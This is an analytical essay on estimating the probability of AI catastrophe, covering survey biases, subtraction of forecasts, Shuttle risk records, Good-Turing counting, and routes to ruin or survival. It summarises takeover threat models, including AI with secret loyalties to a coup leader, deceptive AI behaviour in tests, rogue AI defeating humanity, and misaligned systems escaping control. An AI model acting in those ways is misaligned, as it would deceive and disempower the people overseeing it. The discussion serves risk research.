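Unpacking doesn't always raise estimates. In six studies reported in *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), Redden and Frederick found that it can often make an event seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. They suggest that extra detail makes the event harder to process, and that people take this difficulty as a sign that it's improbable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues had found in 1999 that unpacking an event into components with little support could lower its judged probability. A long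 list of far-fetched AI disasters might therefore make a reader less worried, even if the list was meant to show how much a chain leaves out.

Support theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, such as "by the named routes" and "by some other route", people's probabilities for them will add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below 100%. So asking people only for the share outside a chain might give a different answer from asking for the share inside it and subtracting from 100%.

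#### The AI Impacts questions

Two questions from AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers, look like a test of this on AI risk. In 2022 it asked one random group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. A different group gave a median of 10% for the probability that *human inability to control* future advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome.

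The first event includes the second, so the second can't be more probable. Support theory predicts that people's estimates for the parts of an event will add up to more than the estimate for the whole, and here the estimate for a single part was twice the estimate for the whole. Describing how the catastrophe happens may have made it seem more believable.

This doesn't show that naming a route raises the total, because neither group estimated the total after seeing the route. The groups were also made up of different people, who may disagree, and many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%. AI Impacts got the same two medians in 2023, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A direct test would measure the effect of naming by asking one group about extinction from any AI cause and another about extinction from loss of control, misuse or any other AI cause, then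 comparing their answers.

### Subtracting one estimate from another

Another way to estimate the residual is to ask people for the total probability and the probability of the named route separately, then subtract. With AI Impacts' medians, this gives −5 percentage points for all AI catastrophes that don't involve loss of control. Other published figures give positive answers, but they have less obvious problems.

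The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) to work through Carlsmith's premises. By May 2023, their median probability that all six premises would be true by 2070 was 1%. They also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. Subtracting the 1% leaves 1.4 points, which would make the residual larger than the chain.

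But the 2.4% covers 130 more years than the 1%. If the chance of all six premises being true rose from 1% by 2070 to 2.4% by 2200, these figures would be consistent with no residual. The 2.4% also leaves out catastrophes from AGI built after 2070, so it may be too low for a total by 2200. The two percentages also concern different technologies. Carlsmith's premises are about APS systems, and the superforecasters gave an 80% chance that building these would be possible and affordable by 2070, twice their figure for AGI.

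Even the number for the chain is uncertain. The superforecasters gave 1% for the whole chain, but their medians for its six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Using the product instead would raise the supposed residual from 1.4 percentage points to 2.2. The final 40% is their probability that permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, who considers this largely a question of ethics, gave it 95%. If the survey had stipulated that such disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe, the product would have been 0.5%.

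Good Judgment asked the superforecasters to compare the product of their credences in the six premises with a direct estimate. This is a useful check on the multiplication and the credences, but it wouldn't reveal a missing route, because the direct estimate also covered only futures in which all six premises are true.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same date for its estimates of total and AI-caused extinction risk, so one can be subtracted from the other. The superforecasters' median was 1% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 0.38% for extinction caused by AI. Experts gave 6% and 3%. The differences, 0.62 percentage points for the superforecasters and 3 for the experts, concern extinction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. They don't show how an estimate of AI risk should treat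 unlisted AI routes, and they exclude futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

The quality of the estimates is also a concern. One participant later said that their subgroup had hardly argued, and that most superforecasters in the tournament hadn't engaged deeply with the arguments.

Subtraction can go wrong even when the questions match, because the difference between medians isn't necessarily the median of the differences. Suppose three forecasters give totals of 1%, 4% and 10%, and give the chain 1%, 1% and 9%. Their residuals are 0, 3 and 1 points, with a median of 1. Subtracting the median for the chain from the median total gives 3 points. An author can't detect this discrepancy from published medians and needs each person's answers.

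### A better way to ask

An author who wants other people's help with the residual can avoid most of these problems by changing how she asks:

1. Write down one event and one deadline for every question. State whether misuse counts, and whether permanent disempowerment does.
2. Before showing anyone the chain, ask each person to write down ways the event could happen. Recruit people from several fields. In the 2021 survey, those working on policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, while those in technical fields worried more about technical failures.
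3. Pool the answers and remove duplicates. Describe each route in about the same amount of detail as the chain, so that none of them gets extra weight just for being vivid.
4. Randomly divide people into two groups. Show one group the chain and "any other route", and show the other group the chain, the pooled routes and "any other route".
5. Ask each person for the total risk, the risk through the chain and the risk outside it. Then ask how many of 100 such catastrophes would happen outside the chain. *Support Theory* reports less subadditivity when people judge frequencies, although the car experiment shows that this wording doesn't remove the bias.
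6. Show people where their answers conflict and let them revise. Calculate the residual for each person before taking a median, and publish the spread.

For example, someone might give 9% for the total, 5% for the chain and 2.5% for everything outside it. The parts add up to 7.5%, which is 1.5 points less than her total. If she also says that 40 of 100 catastrophes would happen outside the chain, the formula gives a total of 5% / 0.6, or 8.3%. She may have forgotten something when she gave the 2.5%, or her 9% may have been a quick guess. If she can't decide which estimate to change after thinking about it, a residual of 2.5 to 4 points represents her view better than any single number.

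Comparing the two groups shows how much the list affects the answers. Suppose the people with the short list put 20% of catastrophes outside the chain and those with the long list put 45% there. The longer descriptions might have inflated the second figure, so the author should report totals for both rather than assume that 45% is correct. If the chain's probability is 5.1%, those totals are 6.4% and 9.3%. If the groups give nearly the same share, she has some reason to think that the wording has little effect on the result.

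Asking separately about routes the respondent could describe also helps, because the author can add them to her list. For routes the respondent can't describe, the author can collect only a judgement about how complete the list is. A group may answer every question consistently and still know very little about the list's completeness.

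## Sizing the residual from records, and revising it when a route is named

An author can check how much old risk estimates missed, rather than asking people. Engineers have the best records, because rockets and reactors have failed often enough to show what analysts overlooked.

### What the Space Shuttle estimates missed

NASA's Space Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews, on *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. After the second accident, NASA analysts built a detailed risk model and used it to estimate the risk of each earlier flight. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

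Early estimates of the shuttle's risk were much lower. In 1982 a consulting firm used engineering judgement to put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which is 80 to 800 times too low. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA used 1 in 10,000 before *Challenger*, and a study done for the agency right after the accident gave 1 in 78.

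But in 1983 another firm relied more on failure data and got about 1 in 35, only three times too low. Neither firm could have known what the two accidents would reveal. So poor use of the available information must account for most of the 800-fold error, and missing routes for much less.

To isolate what the analysts had missed, Benjamin and colleagues took the later model and removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Just before the 25th flight, *Challenger*'s last, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time, so overlooked or underestimated scenarios made up around four fifths of it. Before the 87th flight, the actual risk was about three times what an assessment would have found, and those scenarios made up around two thirds.

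Engineers knew before the accidents that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because so many flights had gone well. A probability chain should account for that kind of mistake in the credence it gives to a step.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the shuttle's risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the accidents exposed those causes. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, more debris hit the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80%. An author who lowers her residual because another year has passed without incident should ask whether anyone found and fixed a problem during that year.

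### NASA's margins, and why they don't transfer to AI

The Shuttle was not unusual. Across 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1999, Benjamin and colleagues found that 28% of each system's first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that risk assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and experience have removed many of the early faults.

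The record of nuclear power is similar. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, whose critics complained that no list of accidents could be complete, predicted one core melt for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three in about 15,000 years, or four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, since the study covered American reactors and the count is worldwide. Still, Benjamin and colleagues attribute only one of the three accidents, Fukushima, to a risk that analysts already knew about. On that reading, the study's predicted rate was about right for the accidents it listed, but the list was incomplete, as its critics had said.

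Benjamin and colleagues use cases like these to suggest a margin for new systems. Their margin ratio is the probability of loss from unknown and underappreciated risks divided by the probability from known ones. The last column of the table shows the total risk if the known risk is 1%.

| Margin ratio | Kind of system | Main example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, and the risk has levelled off | Several launchers after 125 flights | 1% |
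| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Delta | 2% |
| About 2 | New technology, moderate time pressure, cost at least as important as safety | Atlas | 3% |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost at least as important as safety | Shuttle | 5% |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond the builders' knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety clearly behind cost | Molniya/Soyuz | Up to 10% |

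The numbers are approximate even for rockets. Benjamin and colleagues found almost no excess over the known risks in Delta's early flights, yet they suggest a ratio of about 1 for systems like Delta.

AI development looks a lot like the last two rows. The technology is new, companies are in a hurry, and they build larger systems without fully understanding the smaller ones. Testing does little to fill this gap in understanding. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests and found that 170 check only for known risks in predefined ways, while just two look for risks that nobody has foreseen.

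Applying these ratios to Carlsmith's 5.1% would give a total of 25.5% with a ratio of 4 and 51% with a ratio of 9.

I don't think either total is justified. Benjamin and colleagues exclude cases where the known risk comes from a limited analysis that deliberately ignores important sources of risk, and Carlsmith deliberately ignores misuse. Benjamin and colleagues also assume that the figure for known risk agrees with the record of similar long-running systems, and no such record exists for powerful AI.

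The omissions also differ in kind. Shuttle analysts added up particular failures, so any failure they overlooked was missing from the total. Carlsmith's disempowerment premise already covers takeover by any method, so multiplying his estimate by five would count many overlooked methods twice. The engineering record is a good reason to distrust a tiny residual for a new technology, but an author can't use it to work out how large the residual should be.

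### Were the newly described AI routes new?

Without a record of AI catastrophes, we can still learn from the record of when people described the routes. Researchers now widely discuss two routes, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups, that seem to have received their first full treatments in 2025. If nobody had thought of them before then, that would suggest older estimates had large gaps.

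#### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control of civilisation without any AI system plotting to take it. It says economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers.

If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose out to companies that don't, and wages will stop being households' main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Each change makes the others harder to stop, since a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the severe version, AI outbids them for land and energy until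 they can't afford to live.

Parts of this idea are old, by the paper's own account. Bostrom's 2002 list includes the possibility that evolutionary development slowly erodes humanity's potential or values. Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy includes a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer have any reason to protect human well-being. In 2024, before the full treatment appeared, Critch put a 50% chance on humanity gradually handing over control in a way that ends in extinction.

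Describing a route in full doesn't settle how likely it is. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls gradual scenarios a "new class" but thinks they are unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that in these scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and all the feedback makes things worse. Real societies also produce movements and conflicts that can slow a technology down or redirect it.

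Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that competition will eventually displace those who resist. Jedlička's objection is therefore best read as a claim that they dismiss resistance too quickly. I find that fairly persuasive, and it's a reason to treat the first probability for any newly described route as provisional.

#### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

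- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty to himself, which they pass on to the systems they help design, until some of those end up running weapons.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and develop weapons.

Earlier work had named this route too. In 2021, Carlsmith mentioned AI empowering the wrong human actors, but excluded it from his estimate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a section on concentration of power, which includes AI entrenching a totalitarian regime. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes an earlier warning about a few individuals controlling superhuman AI. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, published in April 2025, the same month as Davidson and colleagues' work, has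 its own section on coups.

An author who adds this route has to estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe, which can be much lower than the chance of a coup. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself, and a full account has to explain why people can't correct it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, in which the country with the best AI comes to dominate the rest and its ruler uses AI to stay in power indefinitely. To use invented numbers, if a coup in that country had a 5% chance, global dominance a 20% chance after that, and permanence a 50% chance after that, the route would add 0.5%, and using the 5% would overstate it tenfold.

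Her estimate may already include some of these futures. Davidson and colleagues note that a plotter might unknowingly use a misaligned AI, which helps him gain power and later takes it from him. A chain about misaligned AI should cover that case.

#### What the two cases suggest

As with the Shuttle's seals and foam, people had noticed the danger of both routes but had not studied it enough. An author making a list in 2024 could have found both with a few days of reading.

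This is only weak evidence that few unimagined routes remain. It's easy to find forerunners in hindsight, because a label like "concentration of power" fits almost any story about a dictator. A stricter test is whether the earlier description would have led a reader to give the route its own probability. Gradual disempowerment passes, since Critch gave it a probability, but it's less clear whether coups do. The record also can't contain routes nobody has described yet.

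### Counting what a sample has missed

Statisticians have a formula for estimating how much a sample has missed. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose an ecologist catches 20 butterflies. Nine belong to one species, five to another and three to a third, and the last three are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is

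species seen once / all observations = 3/20 = 15%.

This works because each butterfly can be compared with the other 19 as if it were the next catch. Three of the 20 belong to a species that doesn't appear among the others. If the next catch is like the previous ones, it should be a new species about three times in 20.

Someone could count AI routes in the same way. She might take 40 papers, note the main route in each, and find six routes that appear only once. The formula again gives a 15% chance that the next paper describes a route she hasn't seen.

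The formula's 15% estimates the share of papers about unlisted routes, not their share of the risk, because her observations are papers. To estimate a share of catastrophes, she would need a sample of catastrophes. Researchers also choose topics because they are interesting or easy to fund, so a route discussed in ten papers may be less probable than one discussed in none.

The estimate can change without any new information about the risk. If six follow-up papers appeared, one on each of the rare routes, it would fall from 15% to zero. It also depends on how she sorts the papers. Grey and Segerie mention an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit cleanly into one category. Sorting those risks finely would produce many more routes that appear only once than sorting them coarsely.

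The formula is still useful for deciding when to stop searching. Suppose 30 people write down routes before seeing a chain, and only six of their 120 suggestions appear exactly once. The next suggestion has about a 5% chance of being new, so asking more people like them probably isn't worth the trouble, though asking people from a different field might be.

### Unconceived alternatives in science

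The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a broader argument from past omissions in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats its rivals, which is a good method only if they have thought of all the serious rivals. He argues that scientists have repeatedly missed some.

One of Stanford's examples is Darwin, who thought that the parts of a parent's body gave off particles that passed traits to the children. Stanford says Darwin never considered that parents and children might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material. Since past scientists kept missing alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

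The main reply is that there are far more scientists now, with better instruments and methods, so the failures of a few Victorian scientists are weak evidence about modern ones. Stanford has answered that peer review and funding practices can make modern scientists more cautious about exploring unusual theories.

The reply is weaker for AI risk, because the field is small and young and its members read much of the same work. I think Stanford's argument makes it likely that important routes are missing from current lists, but it doesn't give their probability. A new theory of inheritance usually shows that the old one was wrong, whereas a new route to catastrophe may leave the old routes as dangerous as before. So we couldn't derive a residual even from a reliable count of how often scientists missed the right theory.

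### What to do when someone names a route

Neither records nor surveys determine the residual precisely, so an author will have to revise it as she learns more. Suppose she initially assigns 5% and 3% to two named routes, 2% to all other routes, and 90% to no catastrophe, and then someone describes a new route.

She should first check whether the event she is estimating includes the named route. For example, a coup by humans using obedient AI is no reason to change Carlsmith's allowance, because it never covered misuse.

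If the event does include the new route, the table shows what she might do. All figures are percentages.

| | Start | New route fits in the reserve | New route is larger, ratios kept | New route is larger, taken from "no catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First route | 5 | 5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Second route | 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 3 |
| New route | – | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Other routes | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| No catastrophe | 90 | 90 | 88.2 | 88 |
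| Total risk | 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 12 |

In the second column of figures, she gives the new route 1.5% and decides that her 2% reserve already allowed for it. The reserve therefore falls to 0.5%. The total stays at 10% because she has learned where some of the risk was but has no reason to think the overall risk is higher.

In the next column, she gives the new route a 3% chance, which is more than the whole reserve, and still thinks 1% is right for the remaining unlisted routes. Together these take up 4%, leaving 96% for the other three rows, which used to share 98%. If she keeps their ratios, she multiplies each by 96/98. The two routes she named originally then total about 7.8%, and the total risk is about 11.8%. She should be fairly sure about the 3% before revising the other rows, since a vivid description can make a route seem more probable than it is.

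#### Reverse Bayesianism

Keeping the ratios follows reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. In ordinary Bayesian updating, when evidence rules out some possibilities, the probabilities of the rest rise and keep the same ratios to one another. Reverse Bayesianism covers the opposite case, in which someone becomes aware of a new possibility and the probabilities of the old ones fall to make room for it, again in the same ratios.

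The author can follow the rule only in part here. Routes outside her original list rose from 2% to 4%, while the first named route fell slightly, so the ratio between those two more than doubled. She kept the ratios only among the three rows the discovery didn't affect. Karni and Vierø's original theory had no "other" category to complicate the rule, though they added something like one in 2017.

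The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality doesn't generally require keeping the old ratios. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she was working late, and you conclude that they're having an affair. Then somebody suggests something you hadn't thought of, that they could be planning a surprise party for you. This makes an affair less likely relative to another of your original possibilities, that they're just good friends. The ratio changes because the new possibility explains the evidence that had made you suspicious.

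The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose the author's first route is takeover by misaligned AI and her second is a government using AI to make its rule permanent. She gave the first a higher probability partly because some AI systems had behaved deceptively in tests. When she reads about secret loyalties, she realises that someone might have built in the deception deliberately. The first route should then fall relative to the second, so the 96/98 rule would give the wrong result.

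Steele and Stefánsson also argue that there's often no clear line between a person's old beliefs and her new ones. When the author reads about gradual disempowerment, she may notice that her 90% for no catastrophe included futures in which people are comfortable but have permanently lost control. The extra two points should then all come from "no catastrophe", which gives the 12% in the last column.

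The choice of method makes little difference here but matters more when the new route is large. If the new route gets 30% and other routes stay at 1%, keeping the ratios gives a total of 36.6%, while taking everything from "no catastrophe" gives 39%. I'd keep the ratios by default, unless the author can say which of her old futures the new route came from.

### Signs that the reserve isn't working

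An author who never reduces her reserve will end up with a total that grows with the length of her list. If she names ten routes at 1.5% each and puts the reserve back to 2% every time, her estimate goes from 10% to 25%. There are several ways to spot this and related problems:

- **The reserve stays the same after every revision.** Some of what she named should have been inside it.
- **She refills it without giving a reason.** There can be good reasons. A new route that surprised most experts suggests that more are waiting, and so does a search in which many suggestions appear only once. A route that was already in a 2002 list under another name doesn't.
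- **Every revision raises the total.** If she can predict that the next discovery will push her estimate up, she should raise it now. With a reasonable reserve, some discoveries will leave the total unchanged and others will lower it, for example when a close look at a vague worry shows that it wouldn't be permanent.
- **Nothing could lower it.** A thorough search that finds only familiar routes should reduce it a little. So should a safeguard that blocks many methods at once or, if the estimate has a deadline, the deadline getting closer.

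An author can also make the mistake of treating the reserve as a fixed limit. After the first revision in the table, only 0.5% is left. If she insists that the next route fit within that, she will give it at most 0.5%, however strong the evidence. The reserve is an estimate of what she has missed, and she can find out that it was too small.

A dated log lets readers see these problems. For each new route, she records its probability, which rows the points came from, how much is left for other routes, and why. An entry might read "AI-enabled coup, 1.5 points, all from other routes, 0.5 left, no refill because earlier lists already had it as concentration of power". A critic who thinks 0.5 is too low can dispute her reason.

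## Counting unnamed routes to safety

An estimate built from the things that must go right to avoid catastrophe can overstate the risk, because it counts every future it doesn't describe as a catastrophe, including those where humanity survives in some unlisted way. An estimate built from a chain of events leading to catastrophe has the opposite problem, because it leaves out other routes to catastrophe.

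The arithmetic is the same with the outcomes swapped. Let S be survival, and let R stand for "everything on the list goes right". Then

P(S) = P(S and R) + P(S and not R).

Reporting 1 − P(R) as the risk treats the second term as zero. If the inputs are right and R guarantees survival, 1 − P(R) is an upper bound on the risk, just as a chain's product is a lower bound.

### Soares's list of what must go right

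Soares gave an estimate of this kind in a 2022 forum post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He put the chance that AGI ruins the world "in our lifetimes" at above 90%. People had told him that he seemed to expect humanity to hit a small target called catastrophe. He answered that most possible futures end in ruin and that survival is the small target, because it needs three groups of things to go right:

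- The world has to be in a state where AI can help. Some way of using early AGI must be able to stop anyone from destroying the world, a leading organisation must know and accept it, and that organisation must have enough time to carry it out. Governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment. They must see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
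- The organisation that gets there first has to behave well. Its staff must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and avoid splits and leaks.

The groups contain about 15 requirements. Soares gives none of them a probability, so his 90% isn't a product of their probabilities. He also says that some can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run team. So not all of the requirements are strictly necessary, and even his own list leaves room for survival without R.

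He leaves out misuse because he is fairly optimistic about how people would behave if they had cleared all the other hurdles. Including it would raise his total only slightly, since less than 10% of futures get past those hurdles.

Soares had accused others of the multiple-stage fallacy, so he asks whether he is committing its mirror image by multiplying many lowish chances of success. He admits that the requirements are correlated. A civilisation that can meet one is more likely to meet the rest, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances.

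The correlation between requirements can matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 10% chance of becoming much more competent. If it does, it has a 98% chance of meeting each of 15 requirements, and if it doesn't, a 70% chance. Its overall chance of meeting all 15 is 7.8%. Someone who ignored the correlation would give each requirement its average chance of 72.8%, multiply, and get 0.9%.

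Apart from a tiny chance that everything on the list goes right, Soares sees three ways humanity could survive. It might avoid the alignment problem, for instance by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. It might be far more competent than he expects, or his whole model might be wrong.

All of this has to fit within a survival probability of less than 10%. If survival has a 3% chance when Soares's model is right and a 50% chance when it's wrong, the mixture formula keeps the risk above 90% only if the chance that the model is wrong is below about 15%. That is a lot of confidence to place in a toy model of unprecedented events. Soares could also defend his figure by arguing that ruin is likely even if the model is wrong, but he would then need an argument that doesn't depend on the list.

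Readers of the post quickly proposed routes to survival that it doesn't discuss. One objected that the estimate depends on it being almost certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, a premise Soares never states. Another suggested that AGI might be further away than he thinks, or might arrive very gradually.

Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the unstated premise. He argued that human reasoning is poor enough for machines to surpass easily, citing AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in about 72 hours and overtook 2,500 years of human play. This example is decent evidence that AI can far exceed people at a well-defined task, but weaker evidence about a takeover, where an AI must act in a world it can't simulate perfectly, against people who could change the rules.

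### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) set out the routes to survival and assign probabilities to them. They count humanity as surviving if, for the next few thousand years, it avoids extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their personal lives counts as survival, whereas Carlsmith's chain would count it as permanent disempowerment, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

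One argument for doom has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. In each survival story, one of these premises is false.

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough. The main objection is that AI is already improving quickly and may start to improve itself.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the dangerous research. The obstacle is that developers are in a race, and everyone has to stop.
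- **Alignment:** powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy people. But AI and people may compete for resources, and for control of the AI itself.
- **Oversight:** powerful AI would destroy people, but they reliably detect and disable it. Every safety method depends on fallible people or equipment, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years.

Doom requires all four stories to fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones failing. For each story, in the order listed above, the table gives the chances of success assigned by five imaginary people from Cappelen and colleagues' paper. The last column adds an invented 20% chance that humanity survives by an unlisted route if all four stories fail.

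| Person | Chances of success | Risk | Risk with an unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 5% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 17.3% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 38.3% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 52.5% |

For the pessimist, each survival story fails with probability 0.9, so the chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The unlisted route multiplies this by 0.8, which gives about 52%. It removes a fifth of everyone's risk, which is 13 percentage points for the pessimist but little more than one for the moderate optimist. Unlisted survival routes therefore matter most to people with high estimates, and the opposite is true of unlisted routes to catastrophe.

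The figures in the table are correct, but the preprint makes two mistakes in discussing them. It says that someone who gives each story between 5% and 25% should put the risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 24% is the result for five stories. It also says that the optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is the ratio of their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

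Neither mistake affects the main conclusion, that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who is 80% confident of a plateau must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of success to keep the risk below 5%. If she also gives an unlisted route a 20% chance of success, she must still give alignment and oversight about 69%.

### Is the list complete?

At the top level, the list covers every possibility, because AI either becomes extremely powerful or doesn't, and if it does, it either destroys humanity or doesn't. But the four stories are narrower than those alternatives. AI might stop improving because a war or a depression destroys the industry, without any scientific barrier or ban. A powerful AI might want to destroy humanity, escape everyone's control, and still fail.

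Cappelen and colleagues discuss several awkward cases, in which humanity gets lucky every time an AI attacks, people merge with their machines, or rival misaligned systems hold one another in check. They count the merger as alignment and the rivalry as oversight. This broadens both categories, but it improves the estimate only if the probabilities assigned to them account for the added cases. Their pessimism about oversight comes largely from the fallibility of human safety methods, and a balance of power between AI systems might fail more or less often than those methods do.

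In his commentary *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, argues that the method neglects futures with many superhuman AI systems. He sees this as one example of a general tendency to overestimate the probability of doom by overlooking survival stories. In the version of such a future that Cappelen and colleagues discuss in their reply, aligned systems protect humanity by restraining misaligned ones.

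They accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be strange if he missed it for a reason that wasn't on your list.

The analogy assumes what is in dispute. People know why guests miss parties because they have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive powerful AI. A commentator also found a story that its proposers were willing to add, which suggests that others may be missing but doesn't show that they are probable.

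The fifth story's probability is unclear. In one simple model from the reply, aligned and misaligned systems bargain, and humanity keeps a share of the world's resources equal to the aligned systems' share. Humanity then survives even if most systems are misaligned. But the systems might fight instead, the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone, or alignment might make the aligned ones less capable. If the fifth story has a 10% chance of happening when the others fail, the pessimist's risk falls only from 66% to 59%.

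Some criticisms of the method do not concern missing stories. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues fail to show that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, the probability assigned to the alignment story should be corrected.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues in the opposite direction, that someone with no reason to favour any answer should think doom more likely than it first appears, because of how the layers of protection relate to one another. Treating each of the four stories as a coin toss gives a risk of 6.25%, while treating the four stories and doom as five equally likely outcomes gives 20%. Adding an unlisted story lowers these to 3.1% and 16.7%. An author therefore can't work out how much an unlisted survival route lowers the risk just by declaring herself indifferent, because the result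 depends on which possibilities she treats as equally likely.

The four stories also leave out some routes to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over AI without either building a powerful system. Humanity could then be ruined even though the technical plateau held. Their method gives an upper bound on the risk of destruction by extremely powerful AI, but not on the total risk from AI.

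### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

The multiple-stage fallacy makes an event look improbable by multiplying too many modest numbers, and its reverse makes an event look probable by adding too many of them.

If several routes can't happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose 12 such routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 1%, for a total of 12%. An author who feels that 1% sounds dismissive gives each route 2.5% and gets 30%. Each estimate looks reasonable, but the total is two and a half times too high. If the routes can overlap, adding their probabilities also counts some futures more than once. With 12 independent routes at 2.5% each, the chance of at least one is 26%.

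People rarely write this calculation down. More often, they call the case for doom "disjunctive" and rely on the length of the list to make the case. Soares's title uses the word, and it fits his list because failing to meet any one requirement could be fatal. If the 15 requirements were independent and all necessary, the chance of survival would be 46% if each had a 95% chance of being met, and 3.5% if each had an 80% chance. An author's general mood can easily account for the difference between an estimate of 95% and one of 80%.

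A disjunctive argument contains this error only if its author overestimates the probabilities of the separate routes or ignores their overlap, and Soares at least addresses the correlation. Optimists can also abuse long lists. Someone who adds ten more survival stories to the pessimist's four and gives all fourteen a 10% chance lowers the estimated risk from 66% to 23% without learning anything about AI.

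### Doubting a specific vision of the future

Carlsmith has a more general worry that his chain feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that visions of this type are generally wrong, often in ways that people discussing them didn't consider. He says he has tried, hazily, to include this doubt in his probabilities, so a reader who lowers the 5% for the same reason may be counting the doubt twice.

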